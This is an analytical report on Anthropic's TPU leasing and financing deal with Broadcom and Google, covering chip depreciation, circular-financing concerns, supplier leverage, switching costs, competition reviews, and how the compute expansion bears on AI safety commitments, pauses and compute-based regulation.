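Companies that own AI chips disagree about how long the chips stay useful. Google and Microsoft spread the cost of their servers over about six years in their accounts, and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing faster progress in AI. The investor Michael Burry argued later that year that two or three years was more realistic, and that the companies were overstating their profits.

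Chips physically last longer than three years. Amin Vahdat, who oversees Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. That is good evidence that old TPUs can do useful work, but only weak evidence about their price, because Google could be running them on jobs worth a fraction of those the newest chips run.

A simple calculation shows how newer chips reduce the value of old ones. On the cost estimates for the Broadcom portion, a gigawatt of TPUs needs about $3.0 billion a year for its building and electricity, and new chips for it rent for about $7.1 billion. Customers pay for the work a chip does, so if new chips do twice as much per watt at the same rent, each unit of work should sell for half as much. The old chips' owner still has to pay the full cost of the site:

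rent old chips can earn = (site cost + rent of new chips) ÷ improvement per watt − site cost

| New chips do this much more work per watt | Yearly rent for a gigawatt of old chips | Share of original rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $3.7 billion | 53% |
| 2 times | $2.1 billion | 29% |
| 3 times | $0.4 billion | 5% |
| 3.4 times or more | nothing | 0% |

If chips improved by 20% a year, the old ones would earn about 15% of their original rent after five years. At 30% a year, they would earn nothing. So the chips may be worth little when the lease ends. That would matter little to the lenders if five years of rent repaid the whole loan, as the price of the lease suggests it would.

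The risk is greatest in the middle of the lease. If chips improve by 20% a year, a replacement tenant at the start of the third year would pay only 57% of Anthropic's rent, but the vehicle's loan payments would stay the same. Broadcom's support is meant for this situation.

The calculation assumes that anyone who wants new chips can get them. In 2026 they couldn't, and old chips were worth much more than the calculation implies. Smalera reported that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for Colossus 1, a SpaceX site with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts of power. The site opened in 2024, so much of its hardware was already one or two years old. If the price covers nothing else, it comes to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, about five times the estimated yearly cost of the Broadcom portion with its buildings and power.

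Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of power lowers the resale value of old chips. A company that can get new chips but has nowhere to plug them in has reason to replace old ones that do less work per watt. Broadcom's forecast of 15 more gigawatts for Anthropic by the end of 2028 suggests that chips will be plentiful and sites scarce. If that forecast is right, today's prices for old hardware are a poor guide to what a lender could get for it in 2029.

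### Is the financing circular?

Critics of AI spending say the same few companies keep passing money to each other. A supplier lends to its customer or guarantees its debts, the customer buys the supplier's products, and the supplier reports higher sales. Its share price rises, which makes it easier to offer more credit. Each company looks healthier than it would if it had to find independent buyers and lenders.

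The relationship between Anthropic and Broadcom fits much of that description. Broadcom supports the debt that pays for its own chips, and Anthropic is about to become its largest customer for them. The pattern extends to other suppliers, since Google and the three big memory makers have all invested in Anthropic.

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank thought this made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread. It also noted that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The October deal is opaque too. Outsiders know that Broadcom supports $43.5 billion of debt on these chips but not when it would have to pay, so they can't tell how a loss would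 be divided.

The telecoms boom around 2000 is an unhappy precedent. Equipment makers lent heavily to young phone and internet companies. Lucent, then one of the largest American makers, offered to lend Winstar up to $2 billion to buy and install Lucent equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. Internet traffic kept growing, as optimists had predicted, but not soon enough for many of the companies that had borrowed to prepare for it.

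Defenders reply that suppliers have long financed their customers. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and Caterpillar has a finance company for people who buy its machines. A supplier knows its equipment better than a bank does and can resell it more easily, so it often makes sense for the supplier to carry some of the risk. On this view, the arrangement is sound as long as people outside it pay for the final product.

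At 6% interest, the two vehicles would need about $22.8 billion a year in rent, a third of what Anthropic's customers were paying at the annualized rate for the third quarter of 2026. A few of those customers may also be suppliers or investors, but Anthropic has thousands of large customers, far too many for most of them to be suppliers. The charge that AI companies are merely passing the same dollars around is therefore wrong about Anthropic as it stands.

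A better version of the criticism is that Broadcom's guarantee leaves much of the risk with Broadcom, which sells the chips, even though the vehicles bring in cash from outside lenders. Hock Tan said in October that the deal "validates that there is capital available" for AI computing. The senior loans are weak evidence of that, because their lenders rely on Broadcom as well as Anthropic. Blackstone's junior loan is better evidence because nobody has promised to protect it.

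The notes would be more circular than the vehicles if Anthropic used them, because Broadcom would be accepting Anthropic's debt as payment for the use of Broadcom's own products. No outside money would be involved unless Broadcom brought in a partner. Anthropic has not used the notes so far, so counting the $42 billion as money already lent would exaggerate the problem.

Competition may push Broadcom to take on more of this risk. In August Nvidia announced a platform with six investment firms to raise over $500 billion for AI computing. According to 황, the lenders there are meant to judge the equipment's value themselves, whereas Broadcom carries part of that risk for its lenders. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, saw less of a contrast. He told Reuters that Nvidia was already committing "a massive amount of its balance sheet" and that Broadcom had to follow.

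Real demand today doesn't guarantee five years of rent. As of June, customers had committed to future payments of $10.8 billion, which would cover less than half a year's rent for the two vehicles. The lenders also can't spread their risk very widely, because Broadcom's platform mainly serves Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell similar products and would probably suffer from the same downturn. Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, called the financing "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies earning enough to support it.

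## How much hold do Google and Broadcom gain over Anthropic?

Google gains a strong hold over Anthropic by designing the TPUs Anthropic uses, and a much weaker one through its Anthropic shares, which carry no votes. Broadcom has less power over Anthropic than Google does and would lose more if Anthropic failed. Anthropic can already run Claude on other companies' hardware, but if it switched, it would still have to pay for the TPUs, and most alternative suppliers are also its competitors or shareholders.

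### Google's several roles

Google designs the TPU, rents TPUs to Anthropic through its cloud, and owns 13.4% of the company. It also sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers. Google also resells Claude, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Many customers buy Claude through their Google, Amazon or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or nearly $15 billion, up from 11% in 2023.

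Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that the three cloud companies "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It said the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to foresee or reduce.

### What do Google's shares and funding give it?

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the November share sale and put in another $10 billion during it. At the offering price of $83, Google's stake was worth about $147 billion, a paper gain of $114 billion.

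All of these shares are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote unless the law requires one, as Delaware law would if, for example, Anthropic wanted to weaken the rights of Class N shares. Anthropic's co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Google has no role in electing directors or overruling the trust.

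If Google sold its shares to an unrelated buyer, they would generally become voting shares, but the founders would keep their 50.1%. The sale could do more damage by lowering the share price, which would probably fall if Google put even part of its 13.4% stake on the market, though Google would lose money too.

Google's contract also limits its ownership to 14.99%. Google can waive that limit, so it gives Anthropic little protection.

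The funding agreement Google signed in March 2026 gave it more influence at first. Google bought $10 billion of shares and promised more money later. Rijo found in the contract exhibits that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, which are redacted. But Zinner reported that only $20 billion was available at the end of June, and that Anthropic had drawn none of it. Google had probably already invested the other $10 billion. Its $23 billion total would then consist of the first $10 billion, the second $10 billion and roughly $3 billion from earlier years.

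Google also had an option to buy $10 billion of shares at the offering price, and any purchase would reduce the remaining funding by the same amount. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reported that the option was still unused in early November. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explained that Google used it when the sale closed on 20 November, which left $10 billion that Anthropic can request until December 2030.

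Anthropic has to meet conditions in certain computing contracts with other companies to get this money, and Google can defer any part tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic has beaten such targets so far, but it couldn't rely on the money in a slump because it would probably miss the targets just when it needed cash. That was a serious weakness in March, but it matters much less now that Anthropic has around $250 billion in savings, because $10 billion would cover less than two months of its bills for the coming year.

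Investors could easily overlook how close these relationships are, because the prospectus describes Google's stake and contracts outside the sections on major shareholders and related parties. Those sections cover only holders of voting shares, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Adding it Up*.

### Broadcom's conflicts of interest

Anthropic warned in the prospectus that Broadcom's roles as hardware supplier and financing partner create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power. It added that Broadcom's pricing and hardware decisions could make it harder to get enough capacity, according to KSL's *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. Broadcom did not comment.

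If Anthropic had a bad year and wanted to pay its rent with convertible notes instead of cash, Broadcom would want to keep selling chips but, as a lender, would also want to limit how much more Anthropic owed it. It could do that by slowing deliveries or asking for better security on the next order. Broadcom also supplies OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and could send the withheld chips there.

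In November Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares. That is less than 0.1% of the company, too little to change Broadcom's motives when the equipment lease is worth $125.2 billion. As Zinner pointed out, the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

### How could either company constrain Anthropic?

The most obvious way Google and Broadcom could use their hold over Anthropic is to raise prices, but mainly on future orders. Anthropic has already agreed terms for the equipment lease and Google's cloud. It is more exposed on the TPUs due between 2028 and 2031, because their price isn't fixed. A 10% increase would add $12.5 billion to $15 billion to their cost.

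How Google allocates its chips could matter sooner. Anthropic warned that cloud companies may prioritize their own computing needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Google could do this without breaking a contract, by giving Gemini the first chips of each new generation while still delivering everything it owed Anthropic on time. Broadcom was already shipping the TPU 8i to Google in the summer of 2026, while Anthropic was still receiving Ironwood. That may only reflect the order in which the two companies bought the chips, but it gives Gemini's developers a head start.

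Google probably has influence over the Broadcom portion too, because Broadcom presumably needs Google's permission to sell a Google-designed chip to another company. Neither company has published the terms. If Anthropic fell out with Broadcom, Google could use another manufacturing partner, such as MediaTek, but a dispute with Google could threaten both delivery routes.

The third way is hardware design. Google chooses a TPU's memory, number formats and grid size with its own models in mind, and Anthropic has to make Claude run well on the result. Google also writes the compiler, which turns a model's code into instructions for the chip. In August 2025 a change to Anthropic's code exposed a compiler bug that sometimes made Claude fail to consider the most likely next word. Anthropic took more than a week to undo the damage and, although it employs former Google compiler engineers, needed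 Google's help to fix the compiler.

Google may also learn things about Anthropic that help Gemini compete. According to the prospectus, cloud companies can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms, and may gain insight into its operations. For example, Google could infer from a sudden rise in computing use that a large training run had started. Google should learn much less from TPUs in halls that Anthropic leases itself, because Google doesn't operate those sites.

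### Could Anthropic switch suppliers?

Anthropic's best defence is that it already uses several kinds of chip. The software that divides its work among them took "years of significant investment to build", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Forlini. In a funding announcement published by GIC, Anthropic called Amazon its "training partner", so it uses other chips for training as well as inference.

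Anthropic has signed large contracts for Amazon and AMD chips. The Amazon capacity consists of Trainium2 and Trainium3, according to InterCapital, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) describes the AMD order.

| Supplier | Chips | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | Up to 1 GW announced; at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033 | November 2025 |
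| Amazon | Trainium | Up to 5 GW; at least $110.0 billion by 2036 | April 2026 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | May to October 2026 |
| AMD | MI450 GPUs | Up to 2 GW, starting in the first half of 2027 | July 2026 |
| Akamai | Probably Nvidia GPUs | About $11.6 billion over seven years | 2026 |
| Lambda | Mainly Nvidia GPUs | $34.9 billion, but Anthropic may end it | By November 2026 |
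| Nscale | Probably Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion, if Nscale finds financing | By November 2026 |

Anthropic is less independent than the list suggests. Amazon is a shareholder but has its own Nova models, and SpaceX develops competing models and can end its contracts early. Patience argued that using several suppliers protects Anthropic if one fails but still gives the big cloud companies "considerable say over its costs". AMD and Nvidia are better counterweights to Google because chips are their main business. Both also bought Anthropic shares in November.

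TPUs already make up about 40% of the 15 gigawatts that Anthropic had under contract in October, counting the gigawatt due in 2026 and the later five gigawatts. That share could grow. 22V Research (2026) expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade. If Broadcom also delivers the ten gigawatts it forecasts for 2028, its TPUs alone would account for about half of that capacity.

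Anthropic would find it difficult to replace the TPUs. On the middle estimate for Ironwood, 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs can do as much arithmetic as 5.6 gigawatts of Nvidia's GB200s. Newer GPUs would need less power, but Anthropic would still have to compete with other AI companies for several gigawatts of chips and find data centers equipped to run them.

### What does it take to move a model?

Making a model run quickly and correctly on a different chip takes much longer than copying it to another data centre. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so it can be copied in minutes or hours.

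Engineers first have to rewrite the code they tuned by hand for the old chip. Each manufacturer has its own tools: Nvidia has CUDA, AMD has ROCm, Amazon has Neuron for Trainium, and Google has the XLA compiler for TPUs. Common frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX hide some of the differences, but slow code wastes money for a company that spends billions on computing, so its engineers write directly for each chip.

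The engineers then have to divide the model differently among the chips. An AMD rack has 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of memory, or about 430 gigabytes per GPU. Ironwood has 192 gigabytes per chip, but thousands of the chips can be closely linked. A model that needs eight Ironwoods might fit on four AMD GPUs, so the engineers also have to change which chips exchange data and when.

The last step in moving a model to a different kind of chip is testing. Chips round numbers differently, and a tiny difference repeated over many layers can change a model's answer. Engineers compare results on both kinds of chip and look for rare faults that would affect only a few customers. A training run that is stable on one chip can also become unstable on another, so developers would rather change chips between runs than during one.

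Anthropic hasn't published how long it takes to move work to a new chip, but its AMD order allows a rough guess. It announced the order in July 2026, with the first large deliveries due five to eleven months later, and by late October it listed AMD's GPUs among the chips it used. Getting some work running on a new chip may therefore take only a few months, although Anthropic could have started before the announcement. Running Claude efficiently across a gigawatt of new hardware would probably take longer.

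AI should make these moves easier. AMD plans to use Claude to speed up ROCm's development, and each improvement to ROCm makes AMD's GPUs a more credible alternative to TPUs. Anthropic could also use Claude to convert its own code.

The contracts restrict Anthropic more than the software does. Suppose Anthropic owes $10 billion a year for TPUs under a take-or-pay contract, and another company offers the same computing for $6 billion. Moving the work would raise its bill to $16 billion, so it should keep using the TPUs. It can still move individual jobs between chips it has already paid for, which helps when one kind breaks down or suits a task better.

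Fixed contracts also limit what suppliers can demand until they expire. Anthropic bargains mostly over new orders, and a company that doubles its capacity in a year must buy as much again as it already has. As long as Anthropic grows that fast, it can punish a supplier by ordering elsewhere. If it stopped growing, it would lose that leverage and still owe payments under its existing contracts.

### How much do Google and Broadcom need Anthropic?

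Broadcom depends heavily on Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's yearly commitments equal about 39% of revenue for Broadcom but only 4.1% for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Broadcom's percentage should fall as its sales grow, but Anthropic accounts for about half of the gigawatts Broadcom plans to ship in 2027. Broadcom has also promised to support much of the debt on Anthropic's chips, so it could bargain hard over the next order but would be foolish to push Anthropic towards default.

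Google can withstand more conflict, but it has reasons for restraint. The most obvious is its stake in Anthropic, which would lose almost $15 billion in value if Anthropic's share price fell 10%. That is nearly as much as the average yearly minimum that Anthropic owes Google Cloud. Anthropic is also Google's most prominent TPU customer, and its use of the chips helps Google sell them to others. If Google mistreated Anthropic, other AI companies would have a good reason to buy from Nvidia.

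These reasons are strongest while Google can profit from both Claude and Gemini. If one company's models began to take most of the market, Google might decide that Gemini's success was worth more than its stake in Anthropic and the rent combined. Even then, Google would be unlikely to cut Anthropic off deliberately, since that would breach contracts and alarm competition authorities. Favouring Gemini when allocating scarce new chips would be harder to prove and easier to justify as ordinary business.

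### What have competition authorities found?

American and British authorities have examined Google's partnership with Anthropic, and neither found that it broke the law. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a study of Google's and Amazon's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. Its staff reported a year later that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers, limit other companies' access to computing and talent, and give cloud companies sensitive technical and business information. The study imposed no penalties or conditions.

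Britain's Competition and Markets Authority closed its review of Google and Anthropic in November 2024, concluding that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Material influence is the lowest level of control that can trigger a British merger investigation. Two months earlier, the authority had decided that Amazon's partnership with Anthropic didn't qualify for a full investigation.

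In November 2024, as part of its case against Google's monopoly in internet search, the US Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. The department dropped the request in March 2025, saying that a forced sale could have unintended consequences, and asked only for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

These reviews are now a poor guide to Google's influence. When the authorities decided, Google had invested roughly a tenth of its present total, and Anthropic had not yet signed any gigawatt-scale TPU agreements. Google's lack of votes is still a good reason to think it can't direct Anthropic's business, but supply contracts can give a company influence without votes. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC study when she chaired the agency, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried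 regulators, Lichtenberg reported.

No competition case against the partnership has become public since those reviews. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives in October 2026, but *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes the demand as part of an AI safety investigation.

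## What does the expansion mean for AI safety and the pace of AI development?

At least at first, the expansion will probably strengthen Anthropic against its rivals more than it speeds up the whole industry, because other AI companies would otherwise have bought most of the same chips. Anthropic could afford to pause AI development for six months despite its fixed payments, but a pause of several years would be very expensive. The main laws on advanced AI regulate the models Anthropic trains but don't limit how many chips it may own.

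### Why does Anthropic want to be at the frontier?

Anthropic's founders believed that the danger from AI depends heavily on how its developers build it. In their view, a careful company at the frontier can invent safety methods that others copy, attract staff who care about safety, and help the public understand the risks. Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

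The strategy needs a lot of computing power. Researchers can study the most capable models only after someone has trained them, and a company without enough chips to train and sell a leading model soon loses its influence. Researchers may also learn little from safety work on weaker models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei compared alignment research on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He also doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

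Amodei admits "a real tension" here, because a company that is ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Anthropic could therefore keep some of its influence with fewer chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example draws rivals into two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate", so the second race doesn't make up for the first. The two disagree mainly about whether the right choices can make the risks very small, as Amodei thinks they can.

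### What do the critics say?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that recursively self-improving AI (AI systems that build better AI systems) could escape human control, yet racing "to build it first".

More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signers share a distrust of Anthropic but disagree about how fast AI should advance.

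*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the nonprofit accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, of weakening its safety policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The prospectus supports the first charge. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a plan to automate AI research, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed. Anthropic also told investors in the prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

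Some of the criticism comes from inside Anthropic. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September over the risk of human extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed $500 billion in computing contracts among the signs that Anthropic is racing, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied that such deals are ordinary business and came before his September call to slow down. The April 2026 agreement did come before that call, but Anthropic has kept buying since, and raised its minimum commitment to Google by $6.8 billion around the start of November.

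Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's AI safety law, using strict filters against biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been expensive, but thought circumstances had sometimes forced Anthropic to make them.

The April agreement mostly changes who gets the chips in 2027, rather than how fast AI develops. Broadcom already has more demand than it expects to meet, so if Anthropic had turned down the 3.5 gigawatts, Google or OpenAI would probably have used much of the same factory capacity.

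The critics have a stronger case about later years, because large, firm orders encourage suppliers to build more factories and lenders to lend more, and push rivals to place larger orders of their own.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to stop unilaterally. Amodei has defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The usual argument is that a company that stopped alone would fall behind and do little to reduce the overall risk. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* described a vicious cycle in which weaker commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to weaken them further. Other companies have also retreated from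 their pledges, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

In June Anthropic instead said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner", as quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Council on Foreign Relations called this a form of arms control, because several companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think Anthropic's call was genuine. He also said a pause had no chance of happening, because "Elon Musk would never slow down".

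Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July to help build the tools for a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that they wanted government help because each company may prefer that everyone slows down, but falls behind if it does so alone. Large computing contracts make slowing down alone riskier, because a company that loses customers to a faster rival still has to pay for its chips.

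In November, Anthropic slowed down a little on its own. It postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Constantin (2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It was also moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

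The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, took the difference as a sign of investor pressure.

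The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put these measures into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the median results:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pre-training run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
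| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months; 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that developers keep applying the waiting periods as AI improves, and all the figures are very uncertain. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the first delay. But the six-week delay should be much less effective than it sounds, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, and chips that would have run the pre-training can run experiments instead. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may be right that it matters for Anthropic's place in the race, even if it barely affects when dangerous AI arrives.

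Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He supposed that self-improving AI might need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six waits would total 84 days, but the actual delay would be shorter because Anthropic can keep doing research with its previous model during each wait.

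### Does more computing make AI improve faster?

AI improves through more computing and through better methods, which get more out of the same chips. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. But they attributed most of the recent gains to the growth in computing.

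Their estimate allows a rough comparison between the 3.5 gigawatts and better methods. Parekh's chart puts Anthropic's total capacity at 9.5 gigawatts in 2027. If that includes the whole Broadcom portion, Anthropic would have six gigawatts without it:

log₂(9.5 ÷ 6) × 8 months ≈ 5.3 months

Without the Broadcom portion, Anthropic would need about five months of improvements in its methods to make up for the missing chips, or three to nine months using the study's range. This assumes that every gigawatt provides the same amount of computing power. Methods may also be improving faster now. The Straits Times reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If AI's help has doubled the pace at which methods improve, Anthropic would need less than three months instead of five.

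The comparison leaves out the effect of chips on how quickly AI companies discover better methods. Researchers test new ideas by training many small models, so a company with fewer chips would probably make these discoveries more slowly.

Computing power matters more as AI takes over the researchers' work, because AI can write code and suggest ideas quickly, but experiments still need computing power to run. Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code by June, according to Semafor, and it "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to Calvin's list. In the autumn, Anthropic announced that it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

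Suppose a research project spends half its time waiting for experiments, and AI makes the other half ten times as fast. The whole project then goes only 1.8 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

If the company also doubles its chips and the experiments finish in half the time, the project goes 3.3 times as fast as it originally did. Without AI's help, the same extra chips would have made it only 1.33 times as fast. In this example, automation makes extra chips more valuable because waiting for experiments takes up more of the remaining time.

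The evidence on how much chips limit AI research is mixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined four AI companies' spending on researchers and computing. In one version of their model, more research labour could largely replace computing. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments on leading models, labour and computing had to grow together. If the first version is right, large numbers of AI systems doing research could make rapid progress on existing chips, but if the second is right, new capacity such as the Broadcom portion will largely determine how fast automated research can go.

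Even in the first version, a company needs chips to run its AI researchers. Running them is inference, which the TPU 8i does well. If AI can do most AI research by 2028, when many of the new chips will probably start running, the expansion could matter far more than the five-month estimate suggests. If automation stalls, Anthropic will probably use more of the chips to serve customers.

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic is due to receive the 3.5 gigawatts at roughly that time.

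### Do fixed payments make it harder to slow down?

Anthropic would save almost nothing on computing by holding back a finished model for six months, because training would continue. It could still sell its older models, so the cost of the delay would depend on how many customers left for better models.

A pause in training and research would free many of Anthropic's chips but save little money. The Broadcom portion, including buildings and electricity, should cost about $17.7 billion over six months. In the first half of 2026, research accounted for 73% of Anthropic's computing bill. If Anthropic switched off that share of the TPUs, it would save at most $0.8 billion in electricity and still owe about $17 billion. It would save less if its power contracts require payment for unused electricity.

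If Anthropic paused training, it would do better to use its research chips to serve customers than to turn them off. At the third quarter's rate of spending, it could save up to $10 billion in six months if those chips replaced all the short-term capacity it rents. A pause could therefore improve Anthropic's finances at first, while demand for Claude exceeds supply, but would hurt them later, when competitors released better models.

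The next table shows an estimate of what a six-month pause would cost the whole company, based on October's revenue and the payments Anthropic has promised. The estimate leaves out any savings on short-term capacity.

| Six months | Before October 2027 | October 2027 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing bills | $35 billion | $59 billion |
| Other costs | $9 billion | $9 billion |
| Shortfall if revenue stays flat | about $4 billion | about $27 billion |
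| Shortfall if revenue falls by a quarter | about $14 billion | about $37 billion |

Anthropic has around $250 billion in savings, so it could afford any of these. If revenue fell by a quarter, a two-year pause starting in late 2027 would cost about $150 billion, more than half of those savings, and would probably frighten lenders and shareholders long before it ended.

The fixed payments therefore put real pressure on Anthropic not to slow down for long, but they are not a good reason to refuse a short pause. Its recent delays support this, since it postponed a training run while the payments continued. The pressure will grow in late 2027, when the average yearly bill rises by about two-thirds.

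Anthropic could more easily afford a pause that applied to every company, because customers would have no better model to switch to, but it would still have to pay for its chips. No publicly known exit terms in its largest contracts cover a safety pause. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to prefer rules that limit training but let it keep serving customers. In future contracts, it could reduce the conflict between its chip commitments and a pause by paying for the right to postpone deliveries during a coordinated slowdown.

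### Could governments oversee AI through its data centres?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argued that computing is easier to regulate than AI's other ingredients, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Large computing sites are physical and visible, officials can count their chips, and a government can deny chips to a particular buyer. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

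The Broadcom portion fits that description well. It would fill about a dozen sites as large as the average one Fluidstack runs for Anthropic. Each needs permits, cooling equipment and a large power supply, which are hard to conceal. A government could also require Google, Broadcom or TSMC to report where the chips go.

Counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. A hall full of TPUs could show much the same electricity use whether it was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. More than a third of Anthropic's contracted capacity also has no publicly known site.

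Inspectors inside the company could fill some of this gap. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and an agreement promoted by the White House recommends similar steps across the industry, according to Amodei. Such inspectors could also check whether a rival had really paused, which Anthropic made a condition of its own pause.

Most existing rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

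At the speed estimated earlier, the whole 3.5-gigawatt fleet would pass the European threshold in about 41 minutes and the Californian one in about seven hours. Both laws will therefore cover any major model that Anthropic trains on the new chips, but neither requires permission to install the chips. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what the equipment lease costs every 21 minutes.

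President Biden's 2023 executive order came closer to regulating the sites themselves. It required companies to report the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 22,000 Ironwood chips and around 26 megawatts. The smallest known Fluidstack site for Anthropic has more than six times as much power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

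Amodei has asked for stricter rules. In June he wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he proposed that companies assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally. He also wants mandatory outside testing and the 60- to 90-day waiting period. These rules would affect how Anthropic uses its TPUs without changing how many it has.

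Critics point to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Mowshowitz thought it might be no better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Amodei now wants any federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. He also supports three chip bills, but Mowshowitz presents them as ways to restrain China, so they would probably not limit American sites.

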